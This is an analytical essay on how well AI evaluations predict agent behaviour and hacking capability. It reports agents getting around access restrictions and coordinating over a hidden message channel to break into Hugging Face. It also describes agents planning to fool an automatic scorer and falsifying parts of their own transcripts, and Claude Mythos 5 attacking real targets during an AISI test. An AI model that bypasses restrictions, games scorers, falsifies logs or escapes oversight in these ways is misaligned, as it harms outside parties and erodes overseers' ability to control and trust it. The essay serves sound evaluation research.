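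Persistence is a propensity because the agent could stop at an obstacle and report failure, but it keeps trying instead. Whether users want this depends on the obstacle. A mathematician whose first approach to a proof fails wants the agent to try another, but someone who has put a folder off limits wants the agent to leave it alone. The agent sees both obstacles as text, and an error message may come from a fault or a deliberate barrier, so the agent has to judge which it has met.

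Sometimes a model works for a long time because its scaffold uses compaction or sends an instruction to continue when the agent tries to finish. When OpenAI released Astra, it introduced a new way for Codex, its coding agent, to preserve and retrieve context in long sessions. A change like this could let the same model work for much longer without changing how it tends to respond to obstacles.

An evaluator could separate these explanations with fairly simple experiments. To test the scaffold's effect, they could run the same model in two versions of it, one of which ends the run as soon as the agent reports that it cannot continue. To test the agent's own tendency to keep trying, they could run several models in the same scaffold, starting each run just after an obstacle so that the length of the run hardly matters. They could also measure this tendency by timing how long an agent takes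 to report failure on an impossible task, where more time never improves its chance of success.

OpenAI's comparison with earlier models is weaker evidence than these experiments would be. In the case of the published result, the new model took an hour to find a way past the restriction, while earlier models found none and gave up on that part of the task. The earlier models may have stopped because they were inclined to, or because they lacked the skill to get further. OpenAI calls them less persistent but doesn't say whether they had the same scaffold and as much time.

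Two tests that OpenAI published with Astra in September come closer. Both give the agent office work and begin just after it meets a restriction. In the first, the restriction is a warning or an access error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do the forbidden thing in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. In the second, another model has just refused the agent's request. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, nearly always by repeating much the same request, and Astra never did. OpenAI built both tests after Astra's training ended, so Astra could not have trained on them.

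Astra is much better at hacking than the other model, as Zero Energy showed, but it persisted less when it met restrictions. A steep capability curve is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will respect a limit. The tests mostly involve low stakes and omit safeguards that would stop some of these attempts in practice, so the percentages are more useful for comparing the two models than for estimating how often either would misbehave in deployment.

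### Why long runs give more chances for unwanted actions

OpenAI attributes the failures to the same persistence that makes the model useful on hard, open-ended problems, since it also gives the model more chances to take unwanted actions. The chance that a task ends with the agent past a restriction can be written as a product:

*P*(gets past) = *P*(meets a restriction) × *P*(looks for a way round it) × *P*(finds one)

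Suppose an agent meets a restriction in 10% of its tasks, looks for a way around it in 20% of those cases, and finds one in 5% of its searches. It will get past a restriction in about 1 task in 1,000. If all three rates double, that becomes 8 in 1,000. Longer runs raise the chance of meeting a restriction, because the agent takes more steps, and the chance of finding a way around it, because the agent has more time to search. If developers train models to work for days, incidents may therefore increase much faster than run length.

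Hacking evaluations order the agent to find a way in, so they measure only the last factor, however large the token budget. The tests that start with the agent facing a restriction measure the middle one. The first depends on what staff ask the agent to do and how their systems are set up, so a developer can learn this only from real use or a close imitation of it.

The propensity may also change during a run. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs. An agent that forgets a result was meant only for colleagues can break that rule without deciding to. OpenAI doesn't name a cause, but compaction might contribute, since a summary can leave out an instruction.

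### What OpenAI changed

During the pause, OpenAI turned the failures it had observed into new adversarial tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and reports that this kept the model aligned through longer runs. OpenAI also gave users a better view of what the agent was doing in long sessions.

The company also gave the agent a new monitor that reads the whole run so far. Many safety controls judge one action at a time, but OpenAI found that a series of actions that each looked acceptable could lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. If the run seems to be heading past a user's instruction or a safety boundary, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can resume it after a false alarm.

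To test the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged every action they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and, over the several weeks to 20 July, saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

The replay is fairly weak evidence about future failures, because the test cases were the same incidents that had prompted the changes. OpenAI also could not repeat the incidents exactly, because the model does not always take the same action twice and the company could only partly reconstruct the original conditions.

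OpenAI reports that as the model improved on the new tests, which were built from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in actual use. A predictive test needs this relationship, and few developers have reported it for any test of unwanted behaviour. But OpenAI doesn't give failure rates, the number of runs or a comparison with a model that had not improved on the tests. It was also monitoring the model more closely during the same period, with a monitor it had deliberately made cautious at first, so some of the improvement may have come from the monitor.

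A developer could check the claim by building tests from half of its incidents and seeing whether they predict how often the other half recur. That requires a fair number of incidents. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months, which would be too few. It would also help if someone outside the developer counted the incidents. In November, OpenAI began to let outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models' alignment and its monitoring from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

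### Were the failures unpredictable, or were the tests too short?

OpenAI concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", and that developers must combine tests with limited release, close monitoring and the ability to pause. Any finite set of tests leaves something out, but that doesn't mean tests couldn't have caught these particular failures.

Much of the evidence suggests the tests were too short. A test that stopped the agent after half an hour would have missed a failure that took an hour to develop. OpenAI says a useful evaluation should match the length of real runs, and that tests designed for models with shorter runs may miss what models do in longer ones.

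Running more short tests would not necessarily have helped. If the risk of a failure were the same 0.5% in every hour of work, a 72-hour run and 72 separate one-hour tests would each have about a 30% chance of at least one failure, so an evaluator could replace the long run with short ones. But if the agent needs more than an hour to find a way past a restriction, or forgets its instructions only on the second day, none of the 72 short tests will show the failure. OpenAI's findings about its model's hour-long search and fading memory suggest that it was closer to this second case.

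The content of the tests probably mattered as well. The model published its result while working on a benchmark for training a small language model quickly. The benchmark's instructions required publishing, but OpenAI's prohibited it. OpenAI describes this as an internal evaluation, so the failure did appear in a test, though one meant to measure something else. A safety evaluator could have created a similar conflict on purpose by putting something useful behind a restriction and giving the agent enough time, without knowing which weakness the model would find.

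OpenAI could largely settle whether its old tests were too short or lacked the right situations by running them on the original version of the model with the time limit raised to several days and nothing else changed. If the failures appeared, the tests had been too short. The July account reports no such run.

The kind of failure was therefore foreseeable, but its frequency and exact form were much less so. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method for forecasting frequency. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last response and has the new model write a replacement. Graders count the unwanted behaviour in the new responses, and the company compares the count with what happens after release. Across several ChatGPT models, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurs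 10 times in 100,000 responses might have been forecast to occur 15 times.

The results are more mixed in the technical paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. When the rate of some forbidden content changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation's forecasts were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. The worst forecast put a deceptive use of the browser tool at 1.7 per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

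That source of error is a particular problem for long-running agents. When the method simulates agents working inside the company, another language model makes up the tools' responses. To reproduce the spring's failures, the simulation would have had to include weaknesses in OpenAI's restrictions that nobody yet knew about. The conversations also come from older models, which staff may have given shorter tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that past use may not match how people use a more capable model, and that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

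OpenAI later used the simulation to compare Astra with Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks. It reports 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, for actions such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data without approval. However, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Excluding the tasks where either model voiced such a suspicion made little difference to the comparison, but this would not remove tasks where a model suspected a test without saying so.

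Longer tests would fix part of the problem, but they have to fit into the time before release, like the runs on Zero Energy. OpenAI expects agents to work for days or weeks, while Apollo Research had three days in total to test a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it found substantial evidence either way, because it had so little time and the model's outputs so often mentioned being tested.

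Tests built from past failures can also miss related ones. Astra left OpenAI's planted targets alone in every run. AISI then gave it a different test, based on other recent incidents, with simulated hacking tasks and what looked like an accidental internet connection. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so AISI could not say how far these figures would apply to real systems. In September, OpenAI said its staff had noticed agents working for the same user contacting one another, a behaviour that none of its published measurements covered.

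## Two evaluations that reached real systems in 2026

OpenAI disclosed a more serious incident in the same week of July 2026 that it described its long-running model. Agents it was testing on a hacking benchmark had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two weeks later, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations on the open internet.

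Evaluators usually have to infer how a model would do against a real target from how it does against a simulated one. In these incidents, agents moved from simulated targets to real ones during the test, which gives unusually direct evidence about whether performance in simulation carries over to real systems. But nobody designed the incidents as experiments, so there is no control group and no full count of failed attempts.

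### What ExploitGym measures

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark from a May 2026 paper (Willison, 2026). The agent's task is to write proof-of-concept exploits, programs that demonstrate an attack, for known security flaws (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). It proves that its exploit works by retrieving a flag, as in a CTF. The instructions allow it to use only the flaw named in the task.

ExploitGym therefore covers one stage of an attack, turning a known flaw into control over a program. It does not test whether an agent can navigate a company's network. A high score on it would have been weak grounds for predicting a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

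For 198 of the 898 tasks, no model has produced a correct answer despite many attempts, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Some of these tasks are probably impossible, because a real flaw in a program isn't always exploitable. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw.

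That share would be about 270 to 360 tasks, which is more than 198. If both figures are right, models have produced correct answers to at least 70 tasks that nobody could have solved as intended. The developers' estimate may be too high, but models may also have retrieved some flags by other routes. If they did, ExploitGym scores were already too high before July.

### Hard tasks and large budgets

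Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark, but OpenAI found that they accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task.

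OpenAI also gave the agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far beyond those in its products, and agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the message exchange. One explanation is that an agent with more time runs out of legitimate approaches and turns to illegitimate ones. Another is that an agent that runs for days is more likely to be active when other agents start something it can join. Wijk and colleagues found that, of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. OpenAI's figures don't distinguish between these explanations, and the second would hardly apply to a customer who runs one agent.

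Evaluators need hard tasks and large budgets to find the most a model can do, but both made rule-breaking more likely here. Removing impossible tasks would not lose any information about a model's skill, but ordinary work contains impossible tasks too. On 8 May, during a training run, an OpenAI agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not open, and it tried to get past its network restrictions to reach them.

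OpenAI later found that this kind of probing had become more common during one training run, in which it sometimes earned a reward. In late June, a monitoring alert led staff to unusual activity by agents working on ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. These observations gave better warning of the July incident than a benchmark score could have, because they showed what the agents tended to do when something blocked them. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

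### Test settings and production settings

The agents in the ExploitGym runs worked under very different conditions from those in OpenAI's products:

| Condition | ExploitGym runs | OpenAI's products |
|---|---|---|
| Filters for dangerous hacking requests | Off | On |
| Standing instructions to the agent | Short and generic | Encourage it to stay within bounds |
| Review of risky actions by a second model | None | Available in Codex |
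| Reasoning budget | Sometimes far above product limits | Within product limits |
| Other agents | Tens of thousands of parallel runs | A small number of helpers on the same task |

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the agent used a production scaffold and production instructions. OpenAI also replayed some runs from the incident to the second model that reviews risky actions, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

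A reduction of that size suggests that the rate in a bare test setup is a very poor estimate of the rate in a product. It is weaker evidence about the model behind most of the attack, an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI stopped running that model on 25 July, so the later experiments probably used other models.

A large number of agents can also offset a low rate per agent. Suppose each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a forbidden exchange that others can join. The chance that at least one will start one is about 86%. If the rate per agent falls a hundredfold, that chance falls to about 2%, but with 2 million agents at the lower rate, it returns to about 86%. In practice, the agents would also need a shared system to find one another, and agents run by separate customers usually don't have one.

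The production figure is relevant to customers of a released product, but the test without safeguards may better predict what the model would do for an attacker who has bypassed them. For internal use, the distinction between testing and deployment partly disappears, because testing is one of the ways a developer uses its models. The ExploitGym runs were themselves internal use, on the company's own computers.

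### Whether the capability carried over

In its first account of the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) referred to AISI's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol can increasingly sustain long, complex attacks, and wrote that the incident implies these capabilities "do apply in real-world settings". If so, the incident would ease doubts about whether results from cyber ranges transfer to real systems.

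Unlike the ranges, Hugging Face's systems were in daily use, had no planted route through them, and were defended by a security team, which detected the intrusion and shut the agents out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, a 2024 paper, warned that it was unclear how much of a demonstrated capability would carry over to another context. Since July, there has been at least one recorded case of a capability carrying over.

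But the test result matches the incident only loosely. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol in its statement, while Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to the internal model and only about 5% to Sol. AISI's range results are for Sol, so they can't have predicted what the internal model would do.

The scale was different too. On a range, each agent works alone, whereas at OpenAI hundreds of agents divided up the work and shared what they learned. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run. A single-agent test with 50 million or 500 million tokens would therefore have underestimated the group.

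An attacker with enough money could copy the arrangement. At the $10 or $11 an hour that the Astra models cost on Zero Energy, running 700 agents for a day would cost roughly $175,000, though the internal model may have cost more or less. A sum like that would be easily affordable for a state agency but not for most lone criminals.

The agents' success rate also cannot be calculated, because OpenAI reports that they attempted various other break-ins that failed but does not say how many comparable targets they tried. Getting into the only company they tried would be more alarming evidence about companies in general than getting into one of fifty. The effect of Hugging Face's defenders is just as hard to estimate, because many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine. The security team shut out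 the remaining agents the next day.

OpenAI's claim therefore holds as a lower bound. A large group of capable agents, with filters off and days to work, can break into at least one real company. The incident doesn't show how often such a group would succeed or whether one Sol agent could have done the same.

OpenAI set the dates that the independent investigation covered and could redact non-public information, although the investigators say no redaction was important to their conclusions except where noted. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and they warn that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in them.

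### How cheating distorts a capability score

OpenAI first said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found instead that many agents had already concluded their tasks were impossible and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. In a rough classification of 100 agents, about 60% were mainly looking for information about the scorer, and about 30% for solutions or other agents' transcripts. Test designers could remove the motive to search for solutions by keeping them off the internet, but agents would still have a reason to look for information about the scorer.

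Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a way to produce correct flags without exploiting anything. They held off submitting them because they expected the scorer to check how each flag had been obtained. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not set up such a check, so an agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags.

A perfect score would have been badly wrong. All models together have solved only 700 of the 898 tasks, or 78%, even if every recorded solution was genuine. More generally, the score an evaluator sees is:

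*s*(observed) = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*

Here *s* is the honest success rate, and *c* is the share of the remaining attempts in which the agent cheats undetected. A model that honestly solves 60% of tasks and cheats undetected on half of the rest will score 80%, ranking above an honest model that solves 70%.

Cheating is a particular problem for capability curves because *c* may rise with the budget. Suppose a model's honest rate stays at 60% at every budget, but *c* rises from zero to 20% as the budget grows. The observed score then climbs from 60% to 68%, and an evaluator might mistake this increase for the gains from longer runs that AISI and Irregular measured. AISI has found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators need to check the late successes in long runs for cheating before including them in a capability curve.

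Shared answers also make results look more certain than they are. Confidence intervals for repeated attempts assume the attempts are independent. If one agent finds an answer and four others copy it, the evaluator has one independent success, not five. Scores can also be too low, because some agents at OpenAI crashed or ended their own runs in experiments meant to help the others.

Checking the transcript of each success is an obvious remedy only if the transcript is accurate. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they studied, in which agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. The cases they noticed were small and obvious trials. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and an evaluator would be wise to keep a second log where the agent can't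 reach it.

Discarding every cheated success can also mislead, because a real attacker doesn't have to follow the intended route. An agent that gets a flag by defeating the test environment has shown hacking skill, though not the skill being tested. Finding the answer on a public website shows little that would help against a new target. The vast majority of the cheating in OpenAI's review of its training runs involved finding existing answers like this, including some in a project's version history. A report would be more informative if it gave the score without cheated successes and separately listed the cheats that required real skill.

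### AISI's test with internet access

AISI's incident began differently, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the access was meant to let agents download tools, as a capable human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters for dangerous hacking requests.

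In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI has found no evidence of real harm, although it notes that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it.

Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 10% to 36%. The true uncertainty is larger because the runs were not entirely independent. One agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The rate applies only to this task in this setup.

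As at OpenAI, the difficulty of the task contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. But AISI found that agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so fixing the instructions would not have prevented every case. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. AISI had assumed that models with alignment training would not need to be told.

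AISI, an experienced evaluator, failed to predict how a model would behave. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Models' scores on its cyber ranges had been rising for months and could have prompted a review.

### Offline tests resemble deployment less

AISI's general security monitoring flagged the incident on 28 July. Within an hour, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. It also stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned that detecting such incidents after they happen would not be enough (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). AISI has since been introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test.

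Internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, according to Anthropic, and AISI now requires staff to justify it case by case. Zero Energy, which AISI ran in November, had no internet access. AISI is also building finer network controls, which it hopes will keep some of the realism.

Testing offline is safer but less like a real attack. An offline score is still a valid lower bound on what a model could do with an internet connection, but it may understate that ability more than a connected test would.

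Being offline may hurt some models more than others. On Zero Energy, the Astra models built or repaired tools that they lacked, so they may have lost little. A weaker model that depends on other people's tools could lose much more. An offline range might exaggerate the gap between them, even though both worked under the same rules.

Evaluators could restore some realism by giving the agent a stored copy of common tools and documents. They could also estimate how much being offline affects the agent's results by running the same cyber range with and without that library. Neither measure would reproduce a live connection, where the information is current and other people respond to what the agent does. Those responses matter most when evaluators are studying the agent's behaviour. An offline test can show how an agent treats a simulated person, but evaluators can't responsibly test it on real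 people to see whether it treats them the same way.

### Studying the behaviour in simulation

AISI and Anthropic each investigated why Mythos 5 had acted as it did and published their findings on 23 October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. As in the original incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation.

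The people in the replications were simulated, so the conclusion was correct even though the reasoning was bad. In July, some of the people were real. An agent that concludes people are simulated whenever that is convenient could also do so in deployment, where it would nearly always be wrong.

The researchers also asked Mythos 5 about the people outside the task. It frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would harm real people. Its answers therefore predicted its actions poorly, and a questionnaire would have given false reassurance. Other companies' models showed similar but less prominent results.

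Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The warning seems right, since a stated belief may be an excuse. But the rate of such behaviour in a simulation is still not a forecast of the rate in deployment, because some runs may involve a genuine and reasonable belief that nobody could get hurt.

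Simulation results can also conflict with those of other tests. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out one kind of unauthorised attack in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In OpenAI's own tests with planted targets, Astra had behaved much better than Sol. The tests gave the models different instructions and different opportunities to misbehave, so both results can be true. But a company trying to predict which model would behave better in its offices could have found support for either one.

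### When an agent suspects a test

A simulation predicts behaviour best when the agent can't tell it from real use, and this is becoming harder to achieve. In April 2026, AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

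An agent that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave better. The agents at OpenAI had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and their beliefs about how the scorer worked drove much of the cheating. When an agent does behave well, the reason is not always clear. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models did better than Mythos 5. The reason may be improved training, which should carry over to deployment, or awareness of the test, which might not.

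A small calculation shows how large the error could be. If an agent suspects a test in a share *a* of its runs, the rate of bad behaviour that an evaluator measures is:

*m* = *a* × *m*(suspects) + (1 − *a*) × *m*(does not suspect)

Suppose the agent suspects a test in 90% of runs, and misbehaves in 1% of those and 10% of the others. The evaluator measures a rate of 1.9%, but the rate in real use, where the agent suspects nothing, is 10%. Now suppose the agent believes the victims are simulated when it suspects a test, and misbehaves in 20% of those runs but only 2% of the others. The evaluator measures about 18%, and the real rate is 2%. Suspecting a test can therefore make the measured rate far too low or far too high.

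When OpenAI compared Astra with Sol, it set aside the runs in which the agent mentioned a test. This method misses runs in which the agent suspects a test but doesn't say so. The findings on Mythos 5 suggest that an agent may also mention a test without good reason. More realistic tests help with the unspoken suspicions, but an agent that mistakes real people for simulated ones would still be dangerous however good the test was.

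Test awareness affects predictions of capability less. If an agent gains control of a network without cheating, it has shown that it can do so, whether or not it thought the network was real. Failure is more ambiguous, since an agent that recognises a test might hold back on purpose. A hacking test therefore still gives a lower bound on capability, but awareness further weakens the case for treating the result as an upper bound.

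## Authorised trials on real software and live networks

Many organisations pay security professionals to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, which is called penetration testing. Some owners of software and networks have now let AI agents do similar work. These trials come closest to testing transfer directly, because the targets are real and, unlike in the July incidents, someone planned how to count the results.

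On a real target, an agent can find a flaw, prove that an attacker could exploit it, or complete an intrusion by combining exploits until it reaches a goal such as a protected database. Most published results concern finding flaws, and an agent that is good at this may be poor at the other two.

### Ten professionals on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with ten professional testers on the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets, and people were using them throughout the test. Jones (2025) explains in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* that existing puzzle benchmarks lacked the depth and complexity of such an environment.

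Each professional received $2,000 and a student-level account, and worked for up to ten hours over four days. The researchers also ran six existing agents and two versions of ARTEMIS, a scaffold they had built. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model gives tasks to other agents that work in parallel, and a checking module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. ARTEMIS also uses a form of compaction, which let it run for 16 hours, though only the first ten hours count in the comparison.

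A valid finding earned points for severity and technical difficulty, and lost some if the participant had not exploited the flaw. Cybench, in the last column, is a public set of capture-the-flag puzzles.

| Participant | Submissions | Valid | Total score | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals (range) | 3–13 | 3–13 | 25.4–111.4 | – |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | – |
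| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | 48.6% |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 | – |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 | 35% |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 | 45.9% |

The other three agents found nothing. Two refused the task and one stalled early on.

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, behind one professional. That rank depends somewhat on the scoring, since two professionals had 13 valid findings each, and every agent had only one run. But ARTEMIS beat most of the professionals by a large margin, and only one of them scored higher for severity.

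ARTEMIS made false reports far more often than the professionals did. Across both versions, 7 of its 22 submissions were invalid, compared with 2 of the professionals' 71. In one case it reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had only sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

The study's abstract compares $60 an hour for a professional with $18 for the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS, which finished in the middle of the field. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Over ten hours, that version cost roughly $66 per valid finding, compared with $30 for the GPT-5 version and $87 for a professional paid $60 an hour who made the group's average of 6.9 valid findings. These figures exclude the cost of supervision by a researcher, who watched every agent session, and a member of the university's IT department,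 who watched the network.

Agents did worst where they needed a graphical interface. Eight of the ten professionals found a critical flaw in a Windows machine that they could control through a web page. ARTEMIS reported only minor faults on the same system and moved on. But working from the command line helped it with an old server whose web page would not load in modern browsers. Both versions of ARTEMIS exploited this server, which all ten professionals missed.

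Lin and colleagues then chose four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying detail. It found each flaw in at least one trial. They conclude that its main difficulty was recognising where a flaw might be, and that it usually had the technical skill to do the rest. A capture-the-flag puzzle already gives a large hint about location, because it points the agent at one machine that certainly has a flaw. A puzzle score therefore leaves out much of the difficulty ARTEMIS had.

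### What the puzzle scores missed

With GPT-5 as the model, the ARTEMIS and CyAgent scaffolds scored within 3 percentage points of each other on Cybench, a difference Lin and colleagues attributed to chance. On the live network, ARTEMIS scored almost three times as high as CyAgent. An evaluator who had compared the two only on Cybench's puzzles would have concluded that the choice of scaffold hardly mattered.

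The puzzles were no better at predicting how the models would rank on the university network. In the same scaffold, CyAgent, GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on Cybench but came slightly behind it on the network. The stronger version of ARTEMIS also used Sonnet 4 for most of its tasks, though a mix of other models supervised the work. Each setup was run only once, so the small difference between the models in CyAgent could easily be luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the effect of the scaffold.

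Part of that effect comes from how long the agents kept working. Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, so a larger token budget would not have helped either. In a puzzle, an agent can tell it isn't finished until it has the flag, but a real network has no such signal, so the agent has to judge whether there is anything left to find.

Whether a model refused also depended on the scaffold. Claude Code and an agent called MAPTA refused the task, while ARTEMIS, which used the same models, met no refusals in either trial. A test of refusals in one product is therefore weak evidence of whether the same model will refuse in another.

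The study only partly resembled a real attack. The IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. It was also shorter than a typical penetration test, which lasts one to two weeks, and no participant had to complete an intrusion. The best professionals tended to use a flaw to get further into the network, whereas ARTEMIS usually submitted it and looked for another. The result is therefore good evidence about finding and exploiting separate flaws on a live network, but weak evidence about carrying out a whole attack.

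The models in the study are also old now. Repeating it with a newer model like GPT-6 Astra would be worthwhile, but the results would not be directly comparable because the university fixed all the reported flaws before publication. Lin and colleagues hope to build copies of such networks that researchers can attack repeatedly.

More recent surveys suggest that agents still have trouble joining the stages of an attack. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, reports on a review of 111 studies, which found that agents lose track of credentials, sessions and routes between stages. Many of those studies presumably used older models, so the finding may not hold for the ones that beat Zero Energy. Professional testers use AI widely but keep control of it. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites research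 by CREST, an industry body, which found that 81% of firms that imitate known attackers for their clients had gone beyond experimenting with AI, and that agents had limited autonomy.

### Firefox: many flaws, few exploits

The best record of models finding and exploiting flaws comes from work on the web browser Firefox. In late 2025, Anthropic noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly solved CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model reproduces known flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then asked Opus 4.6 to reproduce old Firefox flaws, and it reproduced a high percentage of them. Some of those flaws may have been in its training data, so Anthropic next asked it to find unreported flaws in the current version.

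In two weeks, Opus 4.6 went through nearly 6,000 code files, and Anthropic sent 112 reports to Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox. The reports yielded 22 vulnerabilities, of which Mozilla rated 14 as high severity. The Hacker News (2026) lists the rest as seven moderate and one low. The 14 amount to almost a fifth of all the high-severity flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox in 2025. Roughly one in five reports yielded a vulnerability, but this ratio would be a harsh measure of the model's accuracy because Mozilla had asked for every crash in bulk, including those that Anthropic was not sure were security-related.

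Exploiting the flaws was much harder than finding them. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 the vulnerabilities it had reported and asked for a working attack on each. Several hundred runs, costing about $4,000 in total, produced two exploits. Both worked only in a test version of the browser that lacked some of its protections, including the sandbox, which limits the damage a malicious web page can do. Ben Asher and colleagues judged that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting it.

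A near-perfect CyberGym score therefore went with strong results at finding flaws but was little help in predicting whether a model could exploit them. Predicting that requires a benchmark that tests exploitation. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, the benchmark of flaws in Chrome, by September 2026, so the gap that Ben Asher and colleagues expected to be short-lived has probably narrowed a great deal. However, an attack on a browser's JavaScript engine must also get through the sandbox before it reaches the rest of the computer.

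### From 22 flaws to 271

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the second round. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview identified. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Across all its releases that month, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code.

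Mozilla rates a bug as high-severity if it causes certain kinds of crash, and generally doesn't build an exploit to check. It assumes that someone could exploit any such bug with enough effort. That rule is sensible for deciding what to fix, but it makes the count of 180 high-severity bugs a poor measure of attack ability. An attacker would usually need to combine several of these bugs to break into a computer. Mozilla's logs also show that the models tried many times to escape the sandbox by a route that an earlier redesign had closed.

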